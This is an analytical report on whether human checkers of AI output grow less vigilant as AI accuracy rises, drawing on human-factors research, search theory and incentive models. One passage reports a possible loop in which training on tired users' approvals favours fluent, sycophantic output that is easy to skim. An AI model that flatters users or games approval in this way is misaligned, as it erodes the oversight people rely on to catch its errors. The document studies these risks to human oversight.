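# Declining vigilance as AI accuracy rises, and the cost of the errors that remain

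## The claim that better AI gets checked less, and where it comes from

People who work with automated systems are usually still responsible for catching the systems' mistakes. Pilots watch autopilots, and programmers review code that a language model wrote. Since at least the early 1980s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have worried that people check a system less as it becomes more accurate, and that a larger share of its remaining mistakes then slips through. AI has revived the worry because so much of its governance relies on human review. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act presumes that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve.

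The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his weblog in October 2025 that working well with coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps, seemed to require an intuition for when not to review every line. He found this "deeply uncomfortable". By May 2026 he no longer reviewed every line, even for production systems, as he admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*. He compared the agent to a service run by another team in the same company, where one trusts the interface and looks at the implementation only when something breaks. But each time a model writes the right code without close watching, he risks trusting it "at the wrong moment in the future". He called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people come to treat a lapse as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet.

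Willison's new habit isn't clearly a mistake. He may be taking a growing risk, or he may have stopped doing checks that are no longer worth the effort. Telling which requires weighing the errors he would miss against the work he saves.

### Errors, catches and escapes

The error rate is the share of AI outputs that contain a mistake that matters, before anyone checks them. The catch rate is the share of those mistakes that the checker finds and corrects, and the miss rate is one minus the catch rate. An escaped error is a mistake that passes the check and that somebody then acts on. With these terms,

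expected harm = volume × error rate × miss rate × cost per escaped error

where volume is the number of outputs. The two middle terms multiplied together give the escape rate, the share of all outputs that end up as escaped errors. Naito counts undetected errors with the same product, leaving out the cost.

Discussions of declining vigilance often treat three claims as one: that people check AI less as it improves, that they catch a smaller share of its errors, and that total harm rises. Each claim needs separate evidence.

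Less checking does not necessarily lower the catch rate. Willison (2026) argued in August that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change to software. A developer who replaces an hour of reading with ten minutes of well-chosen tests spends less effort and may well catch more. The catch rate can also fall when the checker works as hard as before, because if a better model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, the rest may be harder to spot.

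Nor does a lower catch rate have to mean more harm. The table gives invented but convenient numbers for 1,000 outputs.

| Situation | Error rate | Miss rate | Errors | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, careful checker | 10% | 20% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Better system, checker who misses four in five | 3% | 80% | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Better system, checker who misses half | 3% | 50% | 30 | 15 | 15 |
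| Much better system, nobody checks | 1% | 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 3% while the share of errors its checker misses rises from 20% to 80%, the share of outputs with an uncaught error rises from 2% to 2.4%. If the miss rate rises only to 50%, that share falls to 1.5%, even though the checker catches a much smaller proportion of errors than before. At a 1% error rate, uncaught errors cannot exceed 1% of outputs, even if the checker misses all of them.

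The last case generalises. Write *e*₀ and *m*₀ for the old error rate and miss rate, and *e*₁ and *m*₁ for the new ones. The new escape rate is *e*₁ × *m*₁. A miss rate cannot exceed 1, so the new escape rate cannot exceed *e*₁. It follows that if

*e*₁ < *e*₀ × *m*₀

then escapes must fall. In words: with volume and cost per error unchanged, escapes cannot rise once the new error rate is below the old error rate times the old miss rate. Above that line, escapes rise only if the new miss rate exceeds *e*₀ × *m*₀ / *e*₁. For the system with 3% errors this threshold is two thirds, so the catch rate would have to drop from 80% to below about 33% before the improvement did any damage.

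Under this bound, the improvement needed to guarantee safety depends on how good the checking used to be. If checkers missed one error in two, any improvement of more than a factor of two is safe. If they missed one in five, the threshold is a factor of five, and if they missed one in fifty, it is a factor of fifty. The guarantee is therefore hardest to meet where review was excellent, which is also where people relied on review most.

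Naito notes that institutions observe only the errors that reviewers detect. Between the first and second rows of the table, caught errors fall from 80 to 6. A manager reading only that record would infer a thirteenfold improvement, even though the number of errors that escaped review had risen.

The bound's main weakness is that volume can grow. Naito argues that in fields where anyone may submit work, such as patent examination, litigation and peer review, greater accuracy can itself increase the number of outputs. Failures then rise if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. In the table's last row, escapes stay below the old figure of 20 until volume doubles. Naito cites a finding that researchers who adopted language models went on to produce 23.7% to 89.3% more preprints, depending on their discipline and background. Even the largest increase is a little short of a doubling,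 and the finding measures the effect of adopting AI, not of AI becoming more accurate.

Each missed error can also do more harm, because people give a trusted system bigger jobs and errors last longer when nobody is looking for them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. If the crew had noticed in the first hour, they would presumably have needed only to change course.

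### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of this worry is *Ironies of Automation* by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London. The paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Its central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

The argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to automate the operator away. This works for the tasks that someone can specify, and leaves the operator with the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The two most important are monitoring the automatic system and taking over (or calling somebody who can) when it fails.

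People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites the finding that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more fundamental problem is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because it was installed to make decisions better and faster than they can, taking more into account. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve a decision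 it was not good enough to make.

Taking over is no easier, because it calls for skills that the operator has stopped using. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, whereas a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill decays without practice, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Within hours, an operator can also lose track of what the process is doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to step in suddenly lacks that feel. Operators take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

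Together, these steps lead to what Bainbridge calls perhaps the final irony: the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge adds that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect people to handle the remaining failures worse, which in the terms used above means a higher miss rate and a higher cost per escaped error. But the paper gives no accident rates and does not try to show that automated plants do more damage in total than manual ones. Some of the argument also depends on time pressure. Bainbridge concludes that people working without it "can be impressive problem solvers" and that they have trouble when they must act fast. Someone reviewing a draft contract or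 a block of code can usually stop and think, which a reactor operator cannot. The points about monitoring and unused knowledge therefore apply fairly directly to AI output, but the point about sudden manual control applies less well, at least until AI systems act in real time.

### Complacency, bias and the conundrum

Later writers turned these ironies into categories that researchers could test. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse is introducing automation without due regard for its effect on human performance, so that designers and managers leave the operator's role as a by-product, which is close to Bainbridge's leftover tasks.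 Disuse matters here because it shows that people can also check too much, since an operator who redoes all of the machine's work gains nothing from having the machine.

Two terms for misuse recur throughout the literature. *Automation complacency* is a failure of monitoring, in which a person checks a machine less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. For example, a developer merges an agent's code without opening it, when the stakes called for a look. *Automation bias* is a failure of decision-making, in which a person follows a machine's advice instead of searching for evidence, even when the advice is wrong. For example, a developer asks the agent whether a function is safe and accepts a wrong "yes", even though documentation open on the same screen contradicts it.

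Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, in which attention plays a central role. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent bias. If that is right, telling people to double-check, which is most of what AI products currently do about the problem, should achieve little.

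Under the definition of complacency, whether someone is complacent depends on how much monitoring the system warrants. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) found that definitions generally agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. Researchers disagree about the norm. Some infer complacency only after an error has got through, which Merritt and colleagues call somewhat circular because it defines the behaviour partly by its supposed result. Others would compare a person's monitoring with an optimal rate, so someone who rarely checks a very reliable system may not be complacent. Merritt and colleagues also allow that shifting attention to other tasks may be rational when reliability is high. The optimal-rate definition is better for this report,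 although it requires anyone who uses the word "complacency" to specify the optimal rate, which few people do.

Endsley, who studies situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next), stated the worry in its most general form. The "automation conundrum" in Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) holds that as a system gains autonomy and becomes more reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. Bainbridge had described what automation does to operators, and Endsley tied the harm to reliability itself, so that each improvement in the machine brings some loss in its operators' performance of these tasks. The claim is limited to awareness and readiness, and does not establish whether the loss ever exceeds the gain. Endsley does not treat the loss as fixed. The slides *Situation Awareness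 and the Future of Automation* conclude that keeping people aware, at a workload they can manage, depends on careful design of the interface and of how people and machine share the work.

### The restatements for generative AI and agents

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) applies Bainbridge's argument to systems that produce text, code and images. It describes how users shift from producing work to evaluating it. Programmers who used to write code now judge code that a model has written, with less sense of how it works. One programmer in the studies it reviews did not see an error immediately and attributed this to not having written the code. Others skimmed the output or looked for familiar keywords and structures instead of reading it through. In law, people who wrote exams with AI help were more likely to miss hidden issues.

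These studies are good evidence that people review generated work superficially, but poor evidence that they do so because AI has become accurate, since the tools date from 2024 or earlier and made plenty of mistakes. Simkute and colleagues list unreliability among the things that make monitoring harder, citing air traffic controllers who could not monitor unreliable automation effectively and detected conflicts better without it. This seems to conflict with Endsley's conundrum. Both can hold, because an unreliable tool can exhaust a checker and a reliable one can make the checker complacent, but then the effect of better accuracy depends on how accurate the tool already was.

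The most recent restatement of the claim is *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which sums up its position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent carries out many steps and repeatedly asks its user to approve the next one. It generates plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. The user stops reading the requests closely, which the field calls approval fatigue, and over time loses the knowledge needed to judge them.

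Mitchell and colleagues then add a step that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on what users approve. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next round of review worse. The error rate in the harm formula would then depend on the miss rate, because careless checking would contribute to the next model's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as possible, and they base their argument on related findings about sycophancy (models that flatter their users), not on a measurement of the loop itself.

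They also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that users judge a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. Others might object that better explanations and logs will fix the problem. They reply that tired people do not read these either, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Both replies seem fair, if not conclusive. Their response to a third objection, that better-aligned systems will need less oversight, is weaker. Part of their answer is that perfect agents are not realistic, but the objection does not require perfection. The bound shows that an error rate below the old escape rate is enough, provided that volume and stakes stay the same. The stronger reply is that they probably will not stay the same with agents, since the appeal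 of an agent is that one can give it more to do.

### Four routes from better accuracy to more harm

Suppose a checker knows the AI's true error rate, bears the consequences of every error she misses, controls her own attention and keeps her skills. When the AI improves, she could check exactly as before and be better off. She would check less only if the time saved were worth more to her than the extra errors she let through. With the volume and stakes of the work fixed, better accuracy can therefore leave people worse off only if at least one of those four conditions fails.

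Users over-trust an AI when they believe its error rate is lower than it is, and a run of successes encourages this. Two hundred correct outputs in a row, which feel like proof, are compatible at the usual 95% confidence level with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. That bound assumes somebody verified all two hundred. A person who has stopped checking will see an unbroken run of successes whatever the error rate is, until a missed error causes trouble. Polished output can also encourage over-trust. Willison remarks that in half an hour he can now produce a code repository with a hundred commits, a beautiful readme and comprehensive tests, and that it looks identical to one that somebody has spent a great deal of care on. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

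The person who skips a check may not be the one harmed by the error. A developer who merges unread code saves an afternoon, but a resulting data leak harms the people whose data is exposed. Even a developer who judges the error rate correctly may therefore check less than everyone else would want. Rising accuracy makes skipping the check more tempting, because it saves the same amount of time while the chance that an error is discovered and traced back to the developer shrinks. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want organisations to keep oversight away from people who benefit from approval, and to drop targets that reward sheer output.

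Attention can lapse against a person's will. A checker can have the right beliefs and every reason to care, watch the screen for the full hour, and still miss the error. Psychologists distinguish the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on, from the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The prevalence effect is more troubling for AI, because a lower error rate by definition makes errors rarer. Because these lapses are involuntary, it isn't obvious that better information or stiffer penalties would help.

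Finally, reviewers can lose the skill of spotting errors, and deciding to look harder does not bring it back. A person who over-trusts a system can learn from one bad failure and return to careful reading the next day, but that only helps if she can still recognise an error. The loss also carries over when a team moves an AI from routine work, where it hardly ever failed, to unfamiliar work, where its error rate is several times higher. The reviewers then have to catch more errors with whatever judgement they have left. Bainbridge's remark about generations applies with some force to new entrants, because a junior programmer who has only ever approved an agent's code has no earlier skill to fall back on.

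## How much checking is worth doing as errors become rarer

A checker has to decide how long to look, even if she knows the AI's error rate, bears the consequences of every error she misses, controls her own attention and keeps her skills. Looking longer finds more errors, but each extra minute finds fewer, until another minute is not worth it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives when she should stop and how that changes as AI improves. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but that matters little for its formulas, which anyone who knows some calculus can rederive.

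The mathematics comes from the Second World War, when the US Navy had to decide how to spread limited effort over a large area of sea to find submarines. Koopman (1957) published the solution in the journal *Operations Research*, after setting out similar results in a confidential report. Hohzaki (2016), in *Search Games*, gives the problem in a simple form. A submarine is in area *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and searching there with effort *φᵢ* finds it, if it is there, with probability 1 − exp(−*φᵢ*). The best plan puts effort ln(*pᵢ*/*λ*) into every area where *pᵢ* exceeds a cutoff *λ*, and none elsewhere. Likelier areas get more effort, and after the search every searched area has the same probability, *λ*, of hiding a submarine that the searchers missed.

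### When another minute of checking pays

Lijo treats an AI's draft as a single area to search. The draft contains an error with probability *q*, and the worker checks it for *V* minutes. If there is an error, finding it takes *κ* (kappa) minutes on average, and the chance that she has found it after *V* minutes is

1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*)

Under this exponential law, an error that she has not yet found is as likely to turn up in the next minute as it was in the first. With *κ* = 5, she finds 18% of errors within one minute, 63% within five and 95% within fifteen. An error that she finds costs *R* minutes to repair. An error that escapes costs *c* minutes later on, where *c* is larger than *R*. She chooses *V* to minimise

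expected total minutes = *V* + *q* × [catch rate × *R* + miss rate × *c*]

After *V* minutes, the probability that the draft still contains an error is *q* × exp(−*V*/*κ*). She would find that error in the next minute with a probability of about 1/*κ*, and finding it would save *c* − *R* minutes. The next minute of checking is therefore worth

*q* × exp(−*V*/*κ*) × (*c* − *R*) / *κ*

minutes, and it costs one. She should go on until the two are equal, which happens when the probability of a remaining error has fallen to

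*b* = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

This is the break-even error rate. If the AI's error rate is already below *b*, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves, and she should not check at all. If it is above *b*, she should check until *q* × exp(−*V*/*κ*) = *b*, which takes

*V* = *κ* × ln(*q*/*b*)

minutes. Checking time thus grows with the logarithm of the error rate. Each tenfold fall in errors removes the same 2.3*κ* minutes, as long as the error rate stays above break-even. And because she always stops at the same remaining probability, the share of outputs that escape with an error is always *b*, however good or bad the AI is.

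In Lijo's example, *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to undo. The break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table gives the best policy at several error rates. The last column excludes the time she spends writing the request and waiting for the draft.

| AI's error rate | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs | Expected total minutes per output |
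|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 8.5 | 25.8 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5.0 | 3.0 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, this checker spends a third as long on each draft and catches 58% of the errors instead of 92%. Even so, the number of errors that escape does not rise, and the total cost of each output roughly halves. A good checker's catch rate falls as errors become rarer, so a falling catch rate does not by itself prove complacency.

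As Lijo points out, better AI makes her work faster but not more accurate, at least until the error rate drops below break-even. Making errors quicker to find does improve accuracy. If clear sources or good tests halved *κ* to 2.5 minutes, the break-even rate would halve too. At a 10% error rate, she would check for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3 and miss only 4.2 errors per 1,000 outputs.

The total in the last column falls as the AI improves, whatever the detection curve, because a calibrated checker who bears all the costs could keep checking as before. This is guaranteed only if the errors become no harder to find and no more costly.

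### Moray's objection to the word "complacency"

The psychologist Neville Moray made a similar point about operators who monitor machines. An operator with several displays cannot watch them all at once, so even the best schedule of glances will miss some failures. We therefore can't tell from a missed failure alone whether the operator looked too rarely. On this view, much so-called complacency is a sensible rate of checking for a machine that seldom fails. In a 2000 passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in poor system design.

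Some evidence fits Moray's view. In an early experiment that Merritt and colleagues cite, the automation's reliability affected how well operators monitored it, but only when they had other tasks to do. That makes sense if people ration their attention, since they need to do so only when other tasks compete for it.

The evidence from a direct comparison with optimal sampling is more mixed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* made this comparison using earlier data from a flight simulation in which participants did several tasks, one of them automated. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with complacency. However, the best sampling strategy in that model was the same whatever the automation's reliability, so high reliability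 alone would not have justified watching less, as it would in Lijo's model. Whether it is sensible to watch less therefore depends on the costs one assumes.

Moray's objection is a strong reason not to infer complacency from missed errors. But it does not show that people sample well, since someone who checks too little also misses errors.

### What over-trust costs

Now suppose that the checker believes the error rate to be *m* times lower than it is. She follows the same rule with the wrong number, so she checks for *κ* × ln *m* minutes less than she should, and *m* times as many errors escape. As long as she still checks a little, her expected loss is

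*κ* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes per output. Take an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and a checker who thinks it is wrong 1% of the time, so that *m* = 10. She checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. Since she also has fewer errors to repair, each output seems to take her about 12.3 minutes less. But 8.5% of outputs now escape with an error instead of 0.85%, and at 600 minutes each the extra escapes cost 45.8 minutes per output. She is 33.5 minutes worse off. If nobody connects those later costs to her checking, she will look like the more productive worker.

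Trusting too little loses less time than trusting too much. A checker who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is spends 11.5 extra minutes checking, but she also catches more errors, which reduces her net loss to 7.0 minutes. The time wasted on needless checks grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which she overestimates the error rate, while the number of escaped errors grows in proportion to the factor by which she underestimates it. Lijo advises anyone who has to be wrong to be wrong "in the paranoid direction".

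Better AI harms a checker only if her over-trust grows as the AI improves. Someone who always underestimates the error rate by the same factor still gains from every improvement. At a 2% error rate, a checker who underestimates it tenfold does no checking and loses only 2.5 minutes per output compared with the best policy. Suppose instead that she was calibrated at a 10% error rate, with a total expected loss of 18.3 minutes per output. The AI then improves to 5%, which impresses her so much that she stops checking. Her expected loss rises to 30 minutes, and the share of outputs with an escaped error rises from 0.85% to 5%. With these stakes, an improvement that leads her to stop checking reduces her total loss only if the new error rate is below about 3.1%, and it also reduces the number of escaped errors only if the rate is below 0.85%.

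### How false beliefs start and why they last

At a 2% error rate, 36% of new users would see no errors in their first 50 outputs by luck alone, even though the AI's error rate is more than twice the break-even rate.

A person can reason well and still reach a false belief. Suppose a user initially expects one error in ten outputs, and holds that view about as firmly as if she had seen ten outputs and found one error. After 108 clean outputs in a row, standard Bayesian updating lowers her estimate to the break-even rate of 0.85%, and under the model's rule she would stop checking. If the true error rate is 2% and she inspects every output perfectly, the chance that her first 108 outputs are all clean is about 11%.

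A user who has stopped checking the AI's work no longer sees the errors that would give her a reason to start again. Too little trust tends to correct itself, because a suspicious user keeps checking and so keeps learning how good the AI is. The mistaken beliefs that last will therefore tend to be overestimates of the AI, which do more harm than underestimates. A user who has stopped checking can still learn from a missed error that comes back to her, but that may take months, and the person who finds it may be a customer who never tells her.

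Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people's ability to tell good AI advice from bad depended heavily on outside feedback. Participants answered science, logic and probability questions, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser and could change their answers. The adviser was always right in one version and always wrong in another. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the adviser that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the adviser that was always right 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48% of the time. Trust started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

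The experiment is a rather extreme case. It used questions that people found hard and only five conversations, and an adviser that is always wrong is very different from one that errs once in fifty outputs. But if people without outside help cannot tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong, they are unlikely to notice the difference between error rates of 0.5% and 2%.

Feedback may not be enough, either. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) discusses corrective feedback that repeatedly fails to change what people say they believe about an AI. It suggests that early feedback may anchor later judgements, or that people may tire of being asked, in which case their beliefs could have changed more than their answers. It proposes testing cumulative summaries of the AI's performance, which seems sensible because few people keep an accurate count of successes and failures in their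 heads.

Colleagues' habits can also mislead workers about how much to check. In the simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), seeing colleagues use AI output without verifying it could lead workers to verify less themselves. Sharing experience alone made workers' trust more alike but did not raise the average. The simulation relies on stylised assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible because people see a colleague skip a check before they see any error that results.

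### How many clean audits justify not checking

A worker who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is below the one she can tolerate. An audit, meaning a check thorough enough to find an error if there is one, can supply it. If the true error rate is *q*, the probability that *k* audits all come out clean is (1 − *q*)^*k*. For a run of clean audits to rule out rates above *q* at 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%. For small *q*, that requires

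*k* ≈ 3 / *q*

clean audits. Tolerating a 2% error rate takes about 150. In Lijo's example, where the tolerable rate is the break-even rate of 0.85%, it takes 352.

With *κ* = 5, catching 95% of errors takes 15 minutes per output, so 352 audits would take 88 hours and could still miss an error. A good AI can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, which is low enough that checking isn't worthwhile, the probability of 352 clean audits is only about 17%. The worker would usually find at least one error and need a longer series to show that the AI was good enough.

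The audits also have to cover the kind of task the user wants to stop checking. Summarising 352 contracts correctly does not show that an AI can draft one. Strictly speaking, a new version of the AI restarts the count, because the old record belongs to a different system. Few individual users will audit this much themselves. An organisation can pool audits across many users, but it then learns the average error rate across their tasks, not the rate for any one user.

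### Where the model's assumptions strain

In the model, each output has at most one important error. The formulas still hold for multiple errors, with the expected number of errors per output in place of *q*, if the errors are independent, each costs *c* if missed, and the same reading can find any of them. But Lijo calculates that if the worker stops reading as soon as she finds an error, escapes rise slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% of outputs at a 30% error rate to 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%. The constant escape rate is therefore only an approximation for people who check that way.

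The exponential law is a stronger assumption. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered it fairly realistic for many military searches but saw "definite drawbacks" in other uses. Someone proofreading a report may spot the obvious mistakes quickly and then slow down, while someone reviewing unfamiliar code may find nothing until she understands what it does. When Lijo tried detection curves of both shapes, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate drifted as the AI changed. But over-trust still made the work no slower and no more accurate in all 12 comparisons, and Lijo proves that this holds for any detection curve. Some searches can also be completed. A worker who compares all nine figures in a brief with their sources can catch every wrong one, as the AI reviewers in Lijo's experiment did when they checked everything.

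Better AI may also leave errors that are harder to find, which would raise *κ*. The guarantee still holds if the improvement only removes errors, because any subtle error that remains was there before, and she was already missing it or spending time on it. But it fails if the AI replaces obvious errors with new, subtle ones. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but finding an error now takes 50 minutes on average instead of 5. The break-even rate rises to 8.5%, so even a calibrated checker should stop checking, and the time she can expect to lose per output rises from 18.3 to 30 minutes. A headline error rate would show only that the AI had halved its mistakes. I think this is the most serious gap in the model as a guide to real AI systems.

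Workers also need to know how much is at stake. At a 2% error rate, a worker should not check at all if each missed error loses an hour, but should check every output for about 16 minutes if each loses a hundred hours. Most people could not say which case describes their work, and a single job often includes both. The formula also minimises average loss, so it counts one disaster the same as many small annoyances that add up to the same total. An organisation that could not survive the disaster should check more than the formula gives.

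In this model, the worker chooses to check for 4.3 minutes, and those minutes are as effective at a 2% error rate as at 30%. If people involuntarily miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, *κ* rises as the AI improves, even if the errors become no subtler. The break-even rate then rises too, and more errors go undetected.

Finally, the analysis so far assumes that the worker bears the full loss from every error she misses. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. Its worker chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result, and her chance of detecting an error can follow the same exponential curve. Access to AI can make her less valuable to her employer, but only if the two value success, failure and effort differently, because otherwise she would decline to use the AI whenever it made her less valuable.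 In one example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. If she cannot spot the AI's errors and finds the work laborious enough, she will rationally delegate it and her employer will get the 65% success rate, even though she has no false beliefs or lapses of attention. The paper also finds that a small difference in workers' ability to verify can separate careful checking from none, and that a better AI can lower the quality of some workers' output by leading them to delegate too much.

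## Why it costs more to pay people to stay alert

An employer that hires someone to check an AI's work usually can't see how carefully she reads. It sees what she hands in, and sometimes learns later whether it was right. The employer can pay her for correct output, but if the AI is right 99% of the time, so is a checker who approves everything unread, and a good record is almost no evidence of her effort. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed that the pay needed to keep people checking therefore rises as AI improves. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they call this the human-AI contracting paradox, in which an employer may rationally decide not to pay for a person even where a person and an AI together would do the best work.

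### What half a checker's effort costs

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a model that makes the arithmetic easy. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. The checker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1. In the simplest case she catches an error with probability *e*, and the effort costs her *e*²/2, so each extra bit of care is harder than the last. If the employer pays her *W* for each correct output, she can expect

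*W* × (1 − *p* + *p* × *e*) − *e*²/2

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate *pW* and her cost at the rate *e*. She stops where the two are equal:

*e* = *pW*

To get half effort, the employer has to offer *W* = 0.5/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. The formula includes the error rate because the worker's effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong.

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct output for half effort | Expected pay per output | Loss per escaped error above which any checking is worth buying |
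|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 90 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 999,000 |

At a 1% error rate, the employer pays the worker 50 for each correct output, although 99 in 100 would have been correct without her. Working at half effort costs her only 0.125, so nearly all of her pay is surplus, which economists call a rent. The rent only moves money from the employer to the worker, so it isn't waste in itself, but it does damage when the employer decides that checking isn't worth paying for.

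The last column shows when that happens. A small amount of effort *e* costs the employer about *e* × (1 − *p*)/*p* in rewards and saves *p* × *e* times the loss from an escaped error. Checking therefore pays only if that loss exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*². When errors become a tenth as common, the same effort requires about ten times the reward and catches a tenth as many errors, so the threshold rises about a hundredfold. An employer that could see effort would pay only 0.125 for half effort, which at a 1% error rate would be worth buying if an escaped error cost more than 25.

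### Whether a cleverer pay rule would help

Yin and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and the worker is risk-neutral (she cares only about average pay), then expected pay must be at least *C*/*p*, where *C* depends on the effort the employer wants. Spot checks of ordinary work do not reduce expected pay, because an employer who inspects one output in ten has to offer ten times the reward for each correct one it inspects.

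They also find that, for a risk-neutral worker, expected pay must still grow at least like log(1/*p*) under any rule that bases pay on which outputs were correct, including bonuses for overall accuracy and for agreement with other workers. This is much slower than growth like 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* rises a hundredfold but log(1/*p*) only triples.

The proof of the logarithmic bound requires one pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer that knows the error rate can escape the bound by tailoring the rule to it. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and the employer pays a bonus of about 82 only if all 100 outputs in a batch are correct. The checker's best choice is again half effort, which earns her the bonus about 61% of the time. Her expected pay is about 50 per batch, or 0.50 per output, compared with 49.75 per output if she were rewarded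 for each correct output separately. At a 0.1% error rate, a batch of 1,000 with a bonus ten times as large also costs about 0.50 per output. The theorem therefore rules out a fixed pay rule that keeps working as AI improves, but not a rule that changes with the AI.

The practical drawback of batches is that the employer has to find out whether every output was right, either by checking everything a second time or by waiting for errors to surface. Many employers could do neither, so the 1/*p* result is more relevant to them.

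These theorems about incentives assume a checker who knows the AI's error rate and the pay rule, and who chooses her effort to maximize her own payoff. Nobody has shown that the pay real checkers demand follows a 1/*p* curve.

### Why an employer might want a worse AI

Bastani and Cachon derive three responses a rational employer may choose: limit or delay its adoption of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because people stay more engaged with it. An invented example shows how each can make sense. Each error that goes uncaught costs the employer 5,000, and the employer pays a reward for each correct output.

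| AI's error rate | Employer's cheapest way to use the AI | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pay 10 per correct output, which buys full effort | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | No checking | 10 | 50 |
| 0.1% | No checking | 1 | 5 |

An employer already using the AI with a 10% error rate would turn down a free upgrade to 1%, because full effort would then cost 100 per output and going without checks would cost 50. An employer choosing between the 1% AI and doing the work by hand for 20 would put off adopting AI. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer would use the AI without checks. Improvement therefore does harm only in a middle range, where better AI raises both the employer's costs and the number of escaped errors. In this example, an AI with an error rate below 0.2% beats the one at 10%.

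The figure of 5,000 assumes that the employer bears all the harm from an error. If customers or strangers bear 99% of it, the employer loses only 50 per error, which is below the threshold of 90, so it pays for no checking even at a 10% error rate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when competing firms deploy AI agents, their spending on verification falls towards the lowest feasible level as their liability for unverified failures approaches zero.

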